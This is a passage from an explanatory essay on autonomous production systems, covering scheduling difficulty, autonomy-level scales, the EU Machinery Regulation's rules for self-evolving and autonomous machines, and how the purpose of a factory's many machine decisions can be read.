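The planning problem remains hard even when the decisions are divided up. Kreowski points out that nearly all planning problems of this kind, such as scheduling and route planning, are NP-hard. Roughly, this means that the time needed by any known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Ten jobs can go through a machine in 3,628,800 different orders, and 20 jobs in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Engineers therefore often use shortcuts that produce an answer quickly, but it is usually not the best one, and they mostly don't know how far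 off it is. So a robot may stand idle because of a poor shortcut rather than a different goal.

### Levels and criteria

Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German network of companies, unions, researchers and ministries that promotes digitally connected production, published a scale in 2019 that resembles the one for cars. At Level 0, people have full control and no assistance. At Level 1, the system assists with selected functions. At Level 2, it works by itself for a time in clearly defined areas, while people set the goals. At Level 3, it covers larger areas, but warns people of problems and proposes solutions for them to confirm. At Level 4, it works and adapts by itself within certain limits, and people can monitor it or intervene in an emergency. At Level 5, it works and adapts by itself in all areas, even when the limits change, and nobody has to be present.

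This scale does not measure the decentralised decision-making that the Bremen definition describes. A central computer could make every decision in a Level 4 plant. Software for each part could choose which machine the part goes to, even if people operate the machines by hand.

*Fachforum autonome Systeme* (2016), an interim report by Hightech-Forum, an expert forum that advised the German government, is more explicit about goals. It requires that a person be able to set the system's main goal and always keep the final say. The system plans and carries out the steps itself, within its room for manoeuvre. The report's model design includes learning, planning and self-regulation, but also gives the operator means of control.

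Kuhn and Liggesmeyer, in the volume on work edited by Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić, call a system autonomous if it reaches a given goal without human help, adapting to a situation for which nobody programmed it in detail. They add that the system's goals are fixed in its programming. Kreowski reports a definition from a NATO volume that also refers to given goals and a changing environment. Germany's economics ministry also expected such systems to connect with one another over the internet. These definitions differ on communication and on whether there must be several decision-makers. They broadly agree that the system adapts to its circumstances without step-by-step direction, and none requires it to choose its own final goal.

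### Machines that develop after release

A machine that keeps learning could become dangerous even if it was safe on delivery. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It excludes weapons, machinery for military purposes and most motor vehicles, so it does not cover all the machines that people call autonomous.

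Safety functions go through the strictest procedure. Suppose a camera system stops a robot arm whenever a person comes near, and uses machine learning to get better at recognising people. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body has to assess such a system before the manufacturer can sell it. If the camera system is built into a larger machine, this requirement covers only the camera system.

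The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", however. Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, or also the far more common ones that learn before delivery and then stay fixed. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* applies the term to AI-based safety systems, which suggests the broader reading. The narrower reading fits some of the wording better, because the Regulation refers to a machine's "intended evolution" during its life, and a fixed model does not evolve. But a manufacturer who wrongly relied on the narrower reading would have sold machines without a compulsory assessment.

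Other duties apply whether or not the learning part performs a safety function. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards, foreseeable at the time of release, that could arise as the machine evolves in intended ways. The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". It must also prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to danger, including changes the machine makes while learning. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer therefore has to decide before the sale how far the machine may develop.

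The Regulation also defines an "autonomous" mobile machine as one with a mode in which its essential safety functions work throughout its operating area without an operator's permanent involvement. The machine has to stay in a protected zone, detect people and obstacles, or both. Where relevant, it also needs a function that lets a supervisor start it, stop it or move it to a safe position remotely, and it must not run while that function is off.

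These rules limit the dangers a machine may pose, but they mostly leave open what it optimises. Robots in the invented warehouse that wait beside their chargers without blocking anyone are probably still within their task and movement space, even if deliveries are late. The Regulation's definition of a substantial modification is also about safety and, unlike the AI Act's, does not mention a change of intended purpose.

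The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, kept the January date but changed how the Machinery Regulation fits with the AI Act. Without it, manufacturers of machines with high-risk AI would have had to comply with both. Instead, the European Commission must add the AI Act's main high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, and these additions must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

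Few machines may be affected at first. According to a British government memorandum, published in Northern Ireland with the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), AI in a machine is high-risk only if it serves as a safety component and the machine is of a type subject to outside assessment. Safety components include AI whose failure could endanger people or property, but not AI that only optimises performance, so the fleet's routing rules would probably not be high-risk.

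### Who can change the objective

In mid-2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots in its warehouses, and said it would improve their travel time by 10 per cent. Amazon develops the robots, runs the warehouses and trained the model on data from them, so it can change what the model optimises without asking a supplier. The operator of the invented fleet could not do this if her contract let only the developer change the score. The 10 per cent is Amazon's own figure and covers only the robots' journeys, so parcels might not arrive any sooner if the delay is elsewhere, such as at the packing tables.

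People who work beside such robots usually cannot change the robots' objective, although they may be the first to notice that it is bad.

### Work with such systems

Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić reported in 2019 that the digital systems in companies had very limited autonomy. Company representatives doubted that robots would soon cope with many variants of a part, with flexible materials, or with picking loose parts out of a bin. These doubts are a poor guide to what robots can do now, but the representatives' concerns about money may be less dated. The systems were expensive, the returns were unclear, and many firms did not know how much more they would have to spend to get one working properly.

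Predictions for employees ranged from secure and demanding jobs to unemployment, loss of skills and closer surveillance. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić conclude that neither the optimists nor the pessimists had enough evidence. They argue that we cannot infer a technology's effects on work from what it can do, because those effects also depend on how firms introduce it and organise the work around it.

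Two chapters in their volume suggest how firms could do this. Norbert Huchler criticises systems that adapt in ways that bypass the strengths of human work. He prefers "complementary" adaptation, in which people and machines divide the work flexibly according to the situation. Thomas Herrmann and Jan Nierhoff argue that people need not lose autonomy when machines gain it. People still have to coordinate the work, and they can help reconfigure and improve the system when they step in. An employee who sends an urgent part to a different machine would then be one more decision-maker in a decentralised system, and her intervention would not count as a failure of the automation.

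She can only do this well if she understands what the machines are about to do. According to the volume, staff often cannot understand the decisions of autonomous systems, which makes it harder to intervene. The Machinery Regulation may help, since it requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to communicate to operators what they will do and why. But even if a robot explains its next move perfectly, she may still not know why the whole floor is congested.

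### Reading a purpose from many small decisions

A factory's purpose may seem beyond doubt, because somebody built or bought it to make something. The Machinery Regulation relies on a similar idea. It defines machinery partly as components that someone has joined together "for a specific application", and it counts several machines as one if people have arranged and controlled them to work as a whole towards the same end. A fleet without a central controller might therefore be a single machine in law, partly because of the end it serves.

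But an observer may be unable to infer that end from what the machines do. In the drilling example, the first part went to B because B would finish it sooner. A rule to join the shorter queue would also have sent it to B, which had 15 minutes of work waiting while A had 30. If A had had only 20 minutes waiting, the two rules would have sent the part to different machines. A would have finished it after 30 minutes and B after 35, but B would still have had the shorter queue. Such cases will occur in a busy plant, but somebody has to look for them.

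Even someone who knew every rule might not know the purpose. An owner could choose the rule of earliest finish because she wants prompt deliveries, or because she wants less unfinished work lying around. The difference would matter once a customer offered to pay more for an urgent order. Her instructions, her contracts and the corrections she makes while the factory is running are better evidence of her purpose than the rules are. So it is plausible that a factory has its owner's purpose, but that does not help an engineer who has only a log of the machines' decisions.

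The claim is weaker when several companies are involved. Kuhn and Liggesmeyer expect autonomous systems to sell machine time on digital marketplaces and negotiate delivery times and prices. The seller's system would try to get a high price and the buyer's a low one, so the two would have no common purpose beyond making a deal. A lorry might also wait half a day at a depot because the supplier's system saves on storage, the carrier's saves on fuel and the retailer's avoids crowded loading bays. Each company could change its own system's objective, but none chose the delay, and all three might have to negotiate to end it.
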